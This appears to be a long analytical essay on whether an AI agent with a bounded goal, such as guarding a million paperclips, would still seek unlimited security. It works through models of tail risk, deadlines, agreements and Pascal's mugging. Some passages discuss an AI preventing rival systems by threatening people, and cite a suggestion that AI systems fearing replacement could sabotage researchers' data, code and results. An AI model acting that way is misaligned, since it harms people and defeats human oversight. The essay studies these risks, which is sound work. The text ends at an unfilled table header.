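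A heavy tail matters a great deal in this model. With the exponential tail, the ceiling only doubles spending on security, from about 9 units to about 18 in a budget of 10,000. Security's share of the budget approaches 100% only when spending on the agent's goal has faster diminishing returns than spending on protection. The model also assumes that these two kinds of spending are separate. A second factory in a distant place, for example, could serve both purposes, and the agent would then have less reason to neglect its goal.

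The agent keeps working on its goal even when the share spent on defence is close to 100%. In the first row, a budget 100 times larger raises spending on the goal about tenfold, from 131 units to about 1,315. But people who want some of the agent's resources may find a bounded agent worse to live with than an unbounded one, because both want to use everything and the bounded one puts nearly all of it into defence.

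### Safety as a luxury good

Spending on health follows a similar pattern. In the United States, health care took 5.2% of total resources in 1950, 9.4% in 1975 and 15.4% in 2000. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) argues that this could be a rational response to rising income. As people get richer, another car or television adds less and less to a year of life, but an extra year remains as enjoyable as before.

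In their basic model, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of a year's consumption. At the best split, the ratio of health spending to consumption equals the percentage by which a 1% rise in health spending lengthens life, divided by the percentage by which a 1% rise in consumption raises the utility of each year. With any bounded utility function, the second percentage eventually falls as consumption grows, so the best share for health rises unless the first percentage falls at least as fast. Most of their projections put that share above 30% by the middle of this century. But if no medicine could keep anyone alive past 100, health spending would stop rising once people lived that long.

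Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, applies the idea to dangerous technology. In his simplest model, each generation decides whether to do research that will probably make it richer but has a small chance of killing everyone alive. If utility has a ceiling, growth eventually stops, because a rich enough generation gains too little from the research to justify the risk. Growth also stops with logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, because the value of staying alive still rises faster than consumption.

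His fuller model divides workers and scientists between consumption and life-saving goods, and it has the same three cases as the budget model. The percentage by which deaths fall when life-saving spending rises by 1% replaces α, and η − 1 replaces γ. If η − 1 is the larger of the two, the share of people producing consumption goods falls towards zero. Consumption still grows, but more slowly than it could.

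Jones puts the elasticity of deaths with respect to health spending between 0.1 and 0.3 in absolute value. Even at 0.25, doubling the spending cuts deaths by only 16%, much as doubling security does little against a very heavy tail. Safety therefore takes priority in the long run if η is above about 1.3. Many estimates of η are higher, though some are below 1. The model predicts that health's share of research spending will rise, and in the United States it rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. Jones treats this as suggestive, since other forces may have driven the rise and not all health research saves lives.

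Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how much a ceiling on utility changes the risks worth taking. He supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. With logarithmic utility, people should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With η equal to 2, which gives utility a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction to become 57% richer. On his scale for η = 2, utility is 0 for death, 6 for life in America today and 7 at the ceiling. Even infinite consumption would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

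These models cap the value of each year but not the number of years. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also helps them live longer, because the cap on the value of consumption doesn't limit the value of adding years. Similarly, an agent that values each century its paperclips survive could have a cap on the value of each century but none on its total utility.

A bounded utility function can also justify large but limited spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, again sets η to 2 and considers a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction within about a decade. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's economic output would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of output a year for the decade, even if people care nothing about future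 generations. Under less favourable assumptions, the best amount can be zero. The removable risk falls exponentially with spending, and by Jones's formula the best amount eventually rises only with the logarithm of income. Its share of a growing economy therefore shrinks, as it does for the agent with an exponential tail.

### Combining bounded utilities

If an agent's utility is a weighted sum of several goals, one goal without a lower bound is usually enough to make the whole utility function unbounded below. Beckstead and Thomas make a related point about agents that are unsure what is valuable: under standard assumptions, an agent that weighs theories of value by expected utility must be reckless if it gives any credence to a reckless theory.

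Average utility across a society can also be minus infinity even when each person's utility is bounded. Millner considers a society in which everyone has the same consumption *c* and a person's utility is −(*v* + *c*)^(−φ). The positive constant *v* keeps each person's utility finite even at zero consumption, and φ, which varies from person to person, measures how strongly they dislike low consumption. Suppose *v* is 0.1 and the share of people with a φ above any given value falls as e^(−φ). If consumption drops to zero, someone with a φ of 1 has a utility of −10. About one person in a million has a φ above 14, and their utility is below −10^14. As φ rises, utility falls faster than the share of people shrinks, so average utility is minus infinity. With these numbers, the same happens whenever consumption is below about 0.27.

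Millner acknowledges that this depends on φ having no upper limit, which may be unreasonable. In any finite population the total loss is finite, but the few people who most dislike low consumption can account for nearly all of it. He therefore doubts that a society's willingness to pay for protection can be inferred from a small sample, which would probably miss these people. The same would apply to a group of AI systems that pooled their resources and maximised the sum of their utilities. The system whose utility had the lowest floor could largely determine how much security the group bought.

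## What would stop an agent that has no other use for its resources?

Once the agent with a bounded goal has made its million paperclips, its only use for spare resources is to guard the paperclips. Using those resources for security then has zero opportunity cost, so under the stopping rule for a fixed loss, the agent never stops as long as doing more makes the paperclips even slightly safer. This is true whether its beliefs about future rivals have a heavy tail or a thin one.

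In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what an agent would find useful to have from what it has reason to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he values the time it would take to get it more than the money, so he doesn't try. An ability with no drawbacks is never bad to have, but that is true by definition, and it is as true of free birthday candles as of power. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that a powerful agent faces only small drawbacks has already assumed something about its desires.

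The worry depends heavily on the cost being exactly zero. This table uses the fixed-loss model with a loss of 1.

| Utility given up per unit of security | Best level, exponential tail | Best level, power law (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−6) | 14 | 1,000 |
| 10^(−12) | 28 | 1 million |
| 10^(−24) | 55 | 1 trillion |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

Even a slight interest in something else ends the agent's demand for security early if its belief about future rivals is thin-tailed. With a heavy-tailed belief, the same interest still leaves the agent wanting a trillion units, which may be more than it will ever have. The heavier the tail, the stronger a competing interest must be to stop the agent in practice.

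### Other aims and deadlines

Designers could try to give the agent a competing interest. *Chaining the evil genie*, an online essay, proposes combining bounded goals with penalties for drastic acts. The penalties only have to make such acts less attractive than the alternatives. Even a badly designed AI system might then prefer to leave for another galaxy and pursue its goals there undisturbed.

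A bounded goal makes the agent easier to deter, because no act can reduce its risk by more than the risk that remains. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of losing everything, a penalty worth 1% of its goal will deter it from seizing a country, even if doing so would make it perfectly safe. The same penalty would not deter an agent with a 10% risk. The penalty also has to apply to something the agent would do for protection. Giving the agent two more goals that it can finish, such as making a million staples and a million pins, only postpones the problem until it has made them.

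A deadline might also stop such an agent. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own intelligence, since that would delay the milk. But this reasoning applies only until the delivery. Afterwards, the agent might doubt that it had brought the milk and turn the Earth into computers to check, because if it found a mistake, it could still bring the milk late, which would be better than never.

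If the goal is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, the agent loses that reason to check. As Bostrom notes, information has no value to an agent that knows the information will never affect its decisions. After ten minutes, the agent could discover a mistake but could no longer correct it. (An agent that suspected its clock was fast would still have a very slight reason to check, and if checking cost nothing, a slight reason would be enough.)

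A recurring goal can also limit how much an agent checks its work. Suppose an agent has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. It could take over the Earth's resources to recount the paperclips and become slightly more certain of this year's total. But the takeover might fail, or provoke people into a fight that ruined next year's production. After thousands of recounts, either outcome is more likely than another counting error, so the agent is better off leaving the Earth alone. This argument requires people to have some chance of resisting successfully.

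*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, an online discussion of Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips, suggests other remedies. Designers could make the agent value halting quickly, or penalise it for using resources, including any used by agents it creates. They could also tell it to stop once its goal has reached some probability *p*. One participant argues that the agent would not have to check whether it had really reached *p*, because it only has to be that certain, not to know that it is. Another raises the more serious problem that whenever the agent's probability of success is below *p*, it has a reason to rewrite itself as a pure maximiser, which may have no stopping rule.

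These remedies work less well for defence than for checking. A deadline stops the checking because it puts the result in the past, but an agent that wants its paperclips to go on existing has no such date. If it has to guard them only until 2040, it can ignore all later rivals, but it will still use everything it has for protection until then. Valuing the near future more than the distant future doesn't have the same effect as a deadline. Bostrom found that an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate would still keep expanding, because the discount reduces the present value of the resources a later expedition would use as much as the present value of what it would gain.

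A goal that repeats every year can even increase the demand for defence. A counting error affects only one year's paperclips, but a rival that defeats the agent stops production in every later year too.

A probability threshold does carry over to defence, but the security level it requires depends on the tail of the agent's belief about rivals. For a 99.9% chance of survival, the agent needs a level of about 7 under the exponential belief, 1,000 under a power law with α = 1, and a million with α = 0.5. If the agent cannot reach the required level, the threshold gives it no stopping point.

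### When protection may not work

The wall in the fixed-loss model stops every rival weaker than itself. A real defence may fail against a weak attacker and hold against a strong one. Suppose an agent with security level *s* survives a rival of strength *x* with probability

*s*^*m*/(*s*^*m* + *x*^*m*),

where *m* measures how reliably the stronger side wins. Against a rival half as strong as its defences, the agent survives 59% of the time if *m* is 0.5, 80% if *m* is 2 and 99.9% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the contest turns into the wall.

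Under a power-law belief, the agent's overall risk is

∫₁^∞ α*x*^(−α−1) · *x*^*m*/(*s*^*m* + *x*^*m*) d*x*.

Replacing *x* with *su* turns this into

α*s*^(−α) ∫ *u*^(*m*−α−1)/(1 + *u*^*m*) d*u*, with *u* running from 1/*s* to infinity.

If *m* is greater than α, the integral approaches a constant as *s* grows, so the risk falls as *s*^(−α). If *m* is smaller than α, the integral grows as *s*^(α−*m*), so the risk falls only as *s*^(−*m*). When *m* and α differ, the risk therefore falls roughly as *s*^(−min(α, *m*)). The agent can lose to an extremely strong rival or to an ordinary one that gets lucky, and at high levels of security most of the risk comes from whichever danger shrinks more slowly.

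| Belief about the rival | Type of contest | Risk at *s* = 100 | Risk at *s* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1 | wall | 1% | 0.01% |
| Power law, α = 1 | *m* = 2 | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| Power law, α = 1 | *m* = 0.5 | 15% | 1.9% |
| Exponential tail | wall | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Exponential tail | *m* = 2 | 0.02% | 0.000002% |
| Exponential tail | *m* = 0.5 | 8% | 0.9% |

In the last row, the agent is almost certain that its rival's strength is below 10, yet at a security level of 10,000 it still has nearly a 1% chance of losing. When the contest is unpredictable, the agent's risk can therefore fall as slowly as it would with a heavy tail, even if its belief about rivals is thin-tailed.

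An agent with no other use for its resources still wants more protection when protection is unreliable, because a higher *s* always reduces the risk a little. Unreliability can even raise the demand of an agent that has other uses for its resources. With α equal to 1 and a cost of one millionth per unit, that agent wants 1,000 units of a perfect wall but nearly 10,000 units of protection if *m* is 0.5. Its demand falls away only when *m* is close to zero, so that strength hardly affects who wins.

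Some rivals may be impossible to withstand. Suppose a fifth of all possible rivals would defeat the agent whatever it built, and the rest follow the power law. Its risk at security level *s* is then 0.2 + 0.8*s*^(−α), which never drops below 20%. The marginal value of security also falls by a fifth, because the protection is wasted one time in five. At a cost of one millionth per unit and α equal to 1, the best level drops from 1,000 to about 894. Unstoppable rivals therefore add a great deal of risk but slightly reduce the demand for security, much like the asteroids that nobody can deflect in Nordhaus's argument. An agent with no other use for its resources still spends them all on defending against the other four-fifths.

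Such an agent therefore keeps adding protection even when the returns are low, and stops only if more protection would achieve nothing or do harm.

### Gaps and saturation

The contest formula depends only on the ratio of *s* to *x*, so doubling both leaves the odds unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this isn't true of all conflicts. In one of their models, an attacker and a defender each find flaws at random in the same software, and the attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has missed. If the software has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, the attacker has *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws on average.

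With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker gets 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when both find all ten. More investment on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the defender's coverage has gaps, and then helps the defender as the gaps close. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. In the Second World War, France had fortified part of its eastern border but not extended those fortifications along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany planned its invasion to exploit the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

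This pattern appears when the defender wins wherever its coverage is complete and has the means to cover everything. Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Then 4 of 100 missiles get through, and 40 of 1,000, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. The ship could not build a solid barrier of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure about drone swarms, which can coordinate their movements and might fill the air around a target.

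If every threat were like the model's ten software flaws, an agent with no other use for its resources would still stop after finding them all, because it would gain nothing from another search. But it would have to know that there were only ten, and the model doesn't include flaws added during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe also point out that technology can create new forms of conflict, such as cyberattacks. An agent preparing for a rival far stronger than anything it has seen can hardly be certain that it has covered every line of attack. If it thinks there is even a tiny chance that it missed one, and it gives up nothing by searching, it will keep searching.

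### When protection creates danger

Suppose each unit of security also adds a small danger *d* of losing the paperclips. While both risks are small, the total is about *s*^(−α) + *ds*. The agent should stop when one more unit adds as much danger as it removes:

α*s*^(−α−1) = *d*, or *s* = (α/*d*)^(1/(α+1)).

This is the same stopping rule as for a fixed loss, except that danger replaces opportunity cost. If *d* is one millionth and α is 1, the agent stops at 1,000, where it faces a 0.1% risk from outside and a 0.1% risk from its own defences. With an exponential tail, it stops at about 14. It leaves any remaining resources idle because spending them on defence would make the paperclips less safe.

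Such danger can come from how others react. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that when attack is easier than defence, states feel more threatened by one another and more inclined to strike first. A state that arms itself for safety may then make its neighbours more dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, since a few weapons can then deter an attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes many weapons and any wars are large. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and less destructive.

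Even before a rival exists, an agent that visibly gathers factories and weapons gives the people who might build one a reason to hurry, and a reason to attack the agent while they still have a chance of winning.

Protection can also create danger. Bostrom observed that even an agent without rivals might avoid some technologies if it were unsure of its own stability. A world government, for example, might choose not to develop weapons that rebels could use against it. Intelligent guards pose a similar risk because they could turn against the agent they protect.

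*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2018), models such an agent in a world where a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. Gans assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in gaining power. A paperclip-making AI would not switch on such a system, because the new system would become the stronger of the two and keep the resources for itself. The paperclip-making AI would still use systems that specialise in research, since it could withhold resources from them.

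The paperclip-maker might try to solve the problem by giving the new system the goal of gathering resources and handing them over. Gans replies that the new system might never consider its job finished, because it would keep accumulating power if it thought there was any chance of needing more later. An agent whose own demand for security is endless for this reason would therefore put itself in danger by building a guard that reasons the same way.

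Gans admits that his result fails if an AI system can improve itself directly while committing its improved self to the original goal. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this would be hard too. Suppose an AI system trained to make paperclips has instead learned to value bending metal into their shape, because bending earned rewards in training. It trains a stronger successor on the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting works better and comes to value casting. The successor scores higher in training, but it is now a powerful competitor for the metal that the first system would bend.

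Researchers have seen trained systems learn the wrong goal in this way. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI system learned to open locked chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Salib adds that an AI system's learned goals are spread across billions of parameters in a form nobody can yet read, so the system could not simply copy them into a differently trained successor.

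Whether an AI system would hold back for this reason depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise the danger, build a more capable system, and align that system, which means making it reliably share its maker's goals. Salib thinks these abilities will probably arrive in that order, since most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human-level ability, provided the AI systems have a say. AI systems already help build their successors at companies such as Anthropic, but people direct that work, so it is little evidence of what the systems would choose for themselves.

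Some improvements would carry much less risk. An agent could add faster processors and more memory, use narrow tools that have no goals of their own, or make copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe, but he doubts that such methods would add as much capability as riskier ones, and warns that even a large increase in speed could change an agent's priorities. He also argues that copies may compete with the original, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. That objection does not apply to an agent whose goal is simply for the million paperclips to exist, because its exact copies would want the same paperclips to survive.

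Under Salib's argument, an agent may also build stronger systems once it knows how to align them. Until then, refusing to build them still leaves it exposed to outside threats. Suppose an agent has a security level of 10 and faces the power law with α = 1, so its risk is 10%. It could build a stronger guard that has a 5% chance of turning on it but would otherwise raise the agent's security level to 1,000. Its total risk would fall to about 5.1%, so it should build the guard. If its security level were already 100, its risk would be only 1%, and it should not build the guard.

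If that 5% danger arises only once, it cannot stop the agent from acquiring more protection later. Danger limits demand only if each further unit of protection adds some danger, and the added danger does not shrink faster than the unit's benefit. In the power-law model with α = 1, the benefit of one more unit falls as 1/*s*². A constant danger per unit eventually exceeds that benefit, however small the danger is, but a danger that falls as 1/*s*³ may never exceed it. The agent can also switch from dangerous kinds of protection to safer ones, such as burying the paperclips deeper.

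### Agreements with rivals

An agent with no other use for its resources would keep adding security for even tiny gains, but it should also be unusually willing to trade resources for peace, because it loses very little safety by giving them up. Suppose it has a million units, each of which provides one unit of security, and its risk follows the power law with α equal to 1. If it spends everything on security, its risk is one in a million. If it gives away 90% of its resources, its risk rises to one in 100,000. It would therefore benefit from giving up that 90% in any agreement that removes a danger greater than nine in a million, as long as the other side doesn't use the resources against it.

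Some proposals would offer AI systems a bargain of this kind. In AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib discusses letting AI systems make contracts, own property and bring legal claims when others interfere with them unreasonably. He is considering systems whose goals only partly overlap with people's, and argues that how they treat us will depend on how we treat them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI system's unintended preferences when doing so is safe and takes few resources, because refusing would needlessly make the system an adversary. The post acknowledges that this will not work indefinitely, especially once such systems are vastly more powerful than people.

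The same difference in power is a problem for agreements with future rivals. A rival that does not exist yet cannot sign anything, so somebody else has to bind it in advance. Its builders could promise to design it to respect the agent's property. Bostrom suggested that an agent might adopt honouring its past commitments as a final goal and let others verify this. Builders could try to give a new system that goal from the start but, as Salib describes, they could not be sure that training had produced the goal they intended. The agent would also need some way to inspect the finished system, or at least to detect builders who never joined the agreement.

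Enforcement by a group would depend less on the rival's goals. Suppose 100 agents, each with a security level of 10, promise to defend any member that a newcomer attacks. If their strengths add up, each member's security level rises to 1,000, and its risk falls from 10% to 0.1% when α is 1. The newcomer would have a reason to respect the members' property unless it were stronger than all of them together. The group would have to last until the rival appears, and its members would have to trust one another. In his model, Gans assumes that agents cannot form coalitions.

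### Preventing rivals instead of withstanding them

Someone who expects the demand for security to be endless can accept all of this and reply that the agent's goal guarantees none of these limits. Other aims depend on its designers, saturation and danger depend on technology, and agreements depend on a partner who can keep them. An agent that faced none of these limits would keep acquiring resources.

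The agent might also stop building defences and try to prevent rivals from appearing. If a rival appears with probability *q*, the agent's risk at security level *s* is *qs*^(−α). Making rivals ten times less likely would cut this risk tenfold. To do the same through defence, the agent would have to raise *s* tenfold if α is 1, a hundredfold if α is 0.5 and ten-thousandfold if α is 0.25. Prevention therefore becomes more attractive as the tail gets heavier. It also works against rivals that no defence could withstand.

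People are the most likely builders of rival AI systems, so an agent that tries to prevent rivals threatens people more than one that only builds defenses. Soares's argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* was about this kind of prevention. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that even an AI system that wanted only one solar system, and had no conflict with people, might regard them as a threat because they could build a rival that wanted the same one. An AI system could also prevent rivals without killing anyone. Salib suggests that AI systems worried about being replaced could corrupt researchers' data, add errors to their code or mislead them with false results. He thinks this might even protect people from building something disastrous.

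Prevention can also backfire, because people who discover the sabotage may try to shut the agent down. That risk restrains the agent only while people are strong enough to resist it. Once they aren't, the agent can push *q* towards zero, but an agent with nothing else to do still has a reason to keep watch unless it becomes certain that nobody anywhere will ever build a rival.

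## May an agent discount the least likely and most extreme rivals?

An agent with no other use for its resources keeps building defences because even a tiny risk is worth reducing. A rule that let it ignore very unlikely dangers might end its demand for security when nothing else does. Philosophers have debated such rules mainly because of a puzzle called Pascal's mugging.

Yudkowsky named the puzzle "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 and returned to it in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A stranger asks you for five dollars. He says he runs our world as a computer simulation and will save a googolplex of lives in his other simulations if you pay. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) He is almost certainly lying. But the expected number of lives saved is a googolplex times the probability that he is honest, so someone who values every life equally should pay unless that probability is below about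 one in a googolplex.

A probability that low is hard to justify. A standard rule for assigning probabilities before seeing evidence halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A description of 332 bits gives a probability of about 10^(−100), which would reduce an offer to save 10^100 lives to an expected value of about one life. Doing the same to an offer of a googolplex lives would take a description of more than 10^100 bits, yet a few words are enough to define that number. Possible stakes can therefore grow much faster than their probabilities shrink, and expected utility may have no finite value.

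The same rule would give an agent a far heavier tail than a power law does. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe a rival with a strength of one googolplex, the rule gives that rival a probability of about 10^(−301). A power law with α equal to 1 gives all strengths beyond that point combined a probability of only 10^(−10^100). But the agent guarding a million paperclips can lose at most 1, so this rival adds at most 10^(−301) to its expected loss. The mugging works only on an agent with an enormous amount to gain or lose.

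### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to give the stranger's offer a much lower probability. In a world of *N* people, only a few can decide the fate of all the others. Someone who doesn't yet know which person they are should therefore put their chance of being one of those few at roughly 1/*N*. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. His version allows up to 10 people to share responsibility for a decision, and up to 10 decisions to settle each person's fate, so the chance is at most 100/*N*.

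Let *p* be the probability that a world exists in which one agent decides the fate of *N* others. The probability that our agent is the one who decides is then *p*/*N*, and its expected stake is

(*p*/*N*) · *N* = *p*.

The size of the stake cancels out. The probabilities in this table are made up.

| Lives at stake, *N* | Probability that such a world exists | Expected stake without the penalty | Expected stake with the penalty |
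|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 10^50 | 1 in a million | 10^44 | 0.000001 |

Without the penalty, the least likely world determines almost everything the agent does. With it, that world hardly matters.

Evidence can restore some of the lost weight. Suppose the stranger makes a gap open in the sky, and this is a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying. The expected stake then rises a billionfold whether he has offered to save 10^50 lives or a googolplex, so an agent with this prior responds to the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise.

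The leverage penalty isn't enough on its own. If the agent gives each offer to save *N* lives a probability of exactly 1/*N*, every offer is worth one expected life, and the endless list of possible offers still adds up to infinity. Yudkowsky also imagines a buyer who haggles with the stranger. Paying five dollars for a 1/*N* chance of saving *N* lives buys one expected life. The buyer instead offers a penny to save *N*/500 lives, gives that promise a probability of 500/*N*, and still gets one expected life. To avoid this, Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity, which makes the values of *p* add up to a finite total.

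### What the penalty covers

The leverage penalty depends on how much the agent can affect, not on how strong its rival is. A rival of strength 10^17 threatens the same million paperclips as a rival of strength 10. If the penalty applies to those paperclips, it reduces the expected loss from both rivals by the same factor, and the agent can offset that factor with the evidence it gets from looking around its warehouse. With α equal to 1 and a cost of one millionth per unit of security, the agent still wants a security level of 1,000.

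The penalty could greatly lower the best level for an agent that thinks it is the only protector of 10^50 future lives, each with a value of 1. Without the penalty, and with the same cost and belief about rivals, the stopping rule for a fixed loss gives a best level of 10^28. If the agent applies the penalty and has no evidence of its special position, its expected stake is about 1 and its best level is 1,000. If it has evidence that favours the special position by a trillion to one, its best level is a billion.

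The penalty can also cancel losses that grow with a rival's strength. Suppose a rival of strength *x* would destroy *x*^β lives that only this agent could protect. The penalty divides the probability of each such case by *x*^β, which leaves the fixed-loss model. This works only if the greater loss consists of more people or things whose fate the agent decides. The penalty does not apply to an agent whose utility is −1/*c*, where *c* is the share of its own resources it still has. That agent's losses become enormous because of the shape of its utility function, and an agent needs no special position in the world to lose its own resources.

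### Ignoring overwhelming evidence

The "Muggle" in Yudkowsky's title applies the penalty and refuses to pay even after the sky opens. The Muggle started with a probability of one in a googolplex, which would take roughly 10^100 bits of evidence to overcome. Nobody could take in that much, and it would always be more likely that the Muggle's own brain had malfunctioned and produced the whole experience. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The Muggle rejects them because they imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, which would give people alive today too much influence.

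The problem is much smaller for stakes that fit inside the known universe. A stake of 10^50 carries a penalty of 10^(−50), which 166 bits of evidence would overcome (2^166 is about 10^50). Yudkowsky makes a similar calculation for humanity. If the reachable galaxies could support 10^80 centuries of life, and everything depends on the hundred billion people who have lived so far, the prior probability of being one of those people is around 10^(−68). Overcoming that takes about 226 bits, and a person's eyes send the brain about a million bits every second.

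This calculation assumes that the evidence is genuine. If an agent had a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing the same evidence because somebody faked it, the evidence can't favour its special position by more than a billion to one, however many bits it contains. Its expected stake is then at most about a billion. Yudkowsky considers that simulations might outnumber real cases by 10^20 to one, which would dilute a person's likely influence but could still leave it very large. He warns against doubting every piece of evidence on such grounds, because someone who does so can never discover that they really are in an important position.

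The penalty restrains an agent whose evidence is weak or whose supposed stakes far exceed anything the known universe could hold. It would do little to restrain an AI system that had really taken charge of a galaxy and kept reliable records.

Yudkowsky was not fully satisfied with the penalty either. After the sky opened, someone who applied the penalty strictly would hand over the five dollars while still believing that the stranger was almost certainly lying. He would rather conclude that his original probability had been a mistake, because a person with good judgement should almost never give something a probability of 10^(−100) and then see strong evidence for it. He admitted that revising the original probability in this way is not ordinary updating on evidence, but defended it as reasonable for a mind with limited computing power. He still described the whole problem as wide open.

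Alex Mennen raised two objections to the penalty, and discussed replies to them in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*. The first concerns what people already believe. Suppose you think there is a 10^(−12) chance that you will see the sky open, and that you would then give the stranger a one-in-a-thousand chance of being honest. You must already give him at least a 10^(−15) chance of being honest, which is far above one in a googolplex. Mennen concludes that people refuse to pay because their utility is bounded. Yudkowsky answers that he would revise his prior only if he saw the evidence, not if he merely imagined it. This seems to me a weak defence of any fixed prior, since a person who can foresee the revision has a reason to make it now.

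Mennen's second objection involves copies of an agent. Suppose *N* copies exist, and a powerful being in disguise approaches one of them and will kill all the others unless that copy pays. If the agent chooses a single policy for all its copies in advance, the policy covers whichever copy the being approaches. The factor of 1/*N* for being that copy disappears, but the stake is still *N*. This case is less far-fetched for software, which can run as many copies, than for a person.

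According to Mennen, critics replied that the agent should also consider a world with the same number of copies, no powerful being, and the usual number of impostors. That world is much more likely, and a policy of paying would repeatedly lose money there. Suppose impostors approach one copy in a million. Paying them five dollars each would cost 5*N*/1,000,000 dollars. Both this cost and the stake grow in proportion to *N*, so the number of copies doesn't affect the comparison, even without a leverage penalty. If the powerful being has a probability of 10^(−30), the policy is worthwhile only if saving a copy is worth more than about 5 × 10^24 dollars.

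### Are "dogmatic" priors legitimate?

A prior that makes large influence improbable can look like wishful thinking, and critics call such priors dogmatic. We normally form beliefs before deciding what to do, but here the belief seems chosen to avoid an unwelcome decision.

Defenders compare penalties on large influence to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If every possible sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely at the start, the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half. To learn anything from the first 99 tosses, we must have favoured regular sequences before the first one. We can't justify this assumption by its past success, because that argument already relies on regularity. We accept it because we could not learn without it. Defenders say we may similarly accept a penalty on large influence because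 we could not make sensible decisions without one.

Usefulness doesn't single out one prior, though, because a penalty of 1/*N*² would also stop the mugger, as would refusing to believe in stakes above 10^80. The agent guarding a million paperclips can't use this defence, because its expected utility is finite without any penalty. It could still reduce the probability density of a rival of strength *x* by a further factor of *x*, which would turn a power law with α = 1 into one with α = 2 and lower its best security level from 1,000 to about 126. But Hanson's argument gives it no reason to do so. That argument relies on only a few people being able to control the fate of everyone else, whereas one very strong rival could threaten everybody at once.

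### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct approach is to ignore any outcome whose probability is low enough. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it.

Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so any rule for making decisions has to tolerate small errors. We may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and Smith concludes that if the rule must tolerate an error of ε, we may also ignore outcomes with a probability below ε. Wilkinson replies in *In defence of fanaticism* that the new rule would have to tolerate errors too. We could then ignore outcomes with a probability below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually every outcome.

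Smith prefers a version that avoids this result. When there are finitely many outcomes, he sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely one. An agent that either keeps or loses its paperclips has only two outcomes, so under this version it can never ignore the risk of losing them.

Monton's argument rests on the fact that we live only once. Maximising expected value tends to work out well over a long enough series of choices, but a person's life is too short for a one-in-a-trillion gamble to have much chance of succeeding. Wilkinson finds this fairly persuasive for choices about one's own life, but less so for moral choices, because so many people make them that the results can average out. The results could also average out for an AI system whose copies made similar choices in millions of separate places, but not for a single agent guarding one irreplaceable stock, which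 it can lose only once.

The simple version of the rule also depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Under a power law with α equal to 1, the chance that a rival's strength is between 1,000 and 2,000 is 1 in 2,000. If the agent splits this range into 1,000 equal bands, each has a probability below one in a million, so an agent that ignores anything below that threshold would ignore the whole range.

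### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas fixed this fault before arguing against the repaired version. That version, tail discounting, ranks outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the bad tail if the probability of getting it or something worse is below ε, and in the good tail if the probability of getting it or something better is below ε. The agent compares its options by their expected value outside the tails, and uses the tails only to break ties. Splitting an outcome into smaller pieces no longer affects the comparison.

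In the power-law model, the probability of defeat is *s*^(−α), which falls to ε when the security level reaches

*s* = ε^(−1/α).

Beyond that level, the remaining risk is in the bad tail and more protection has only tie-breaking value.

| Threshold ε | Exponential tail | Power law, α = 2 | Power law, α = 1 | Power law, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
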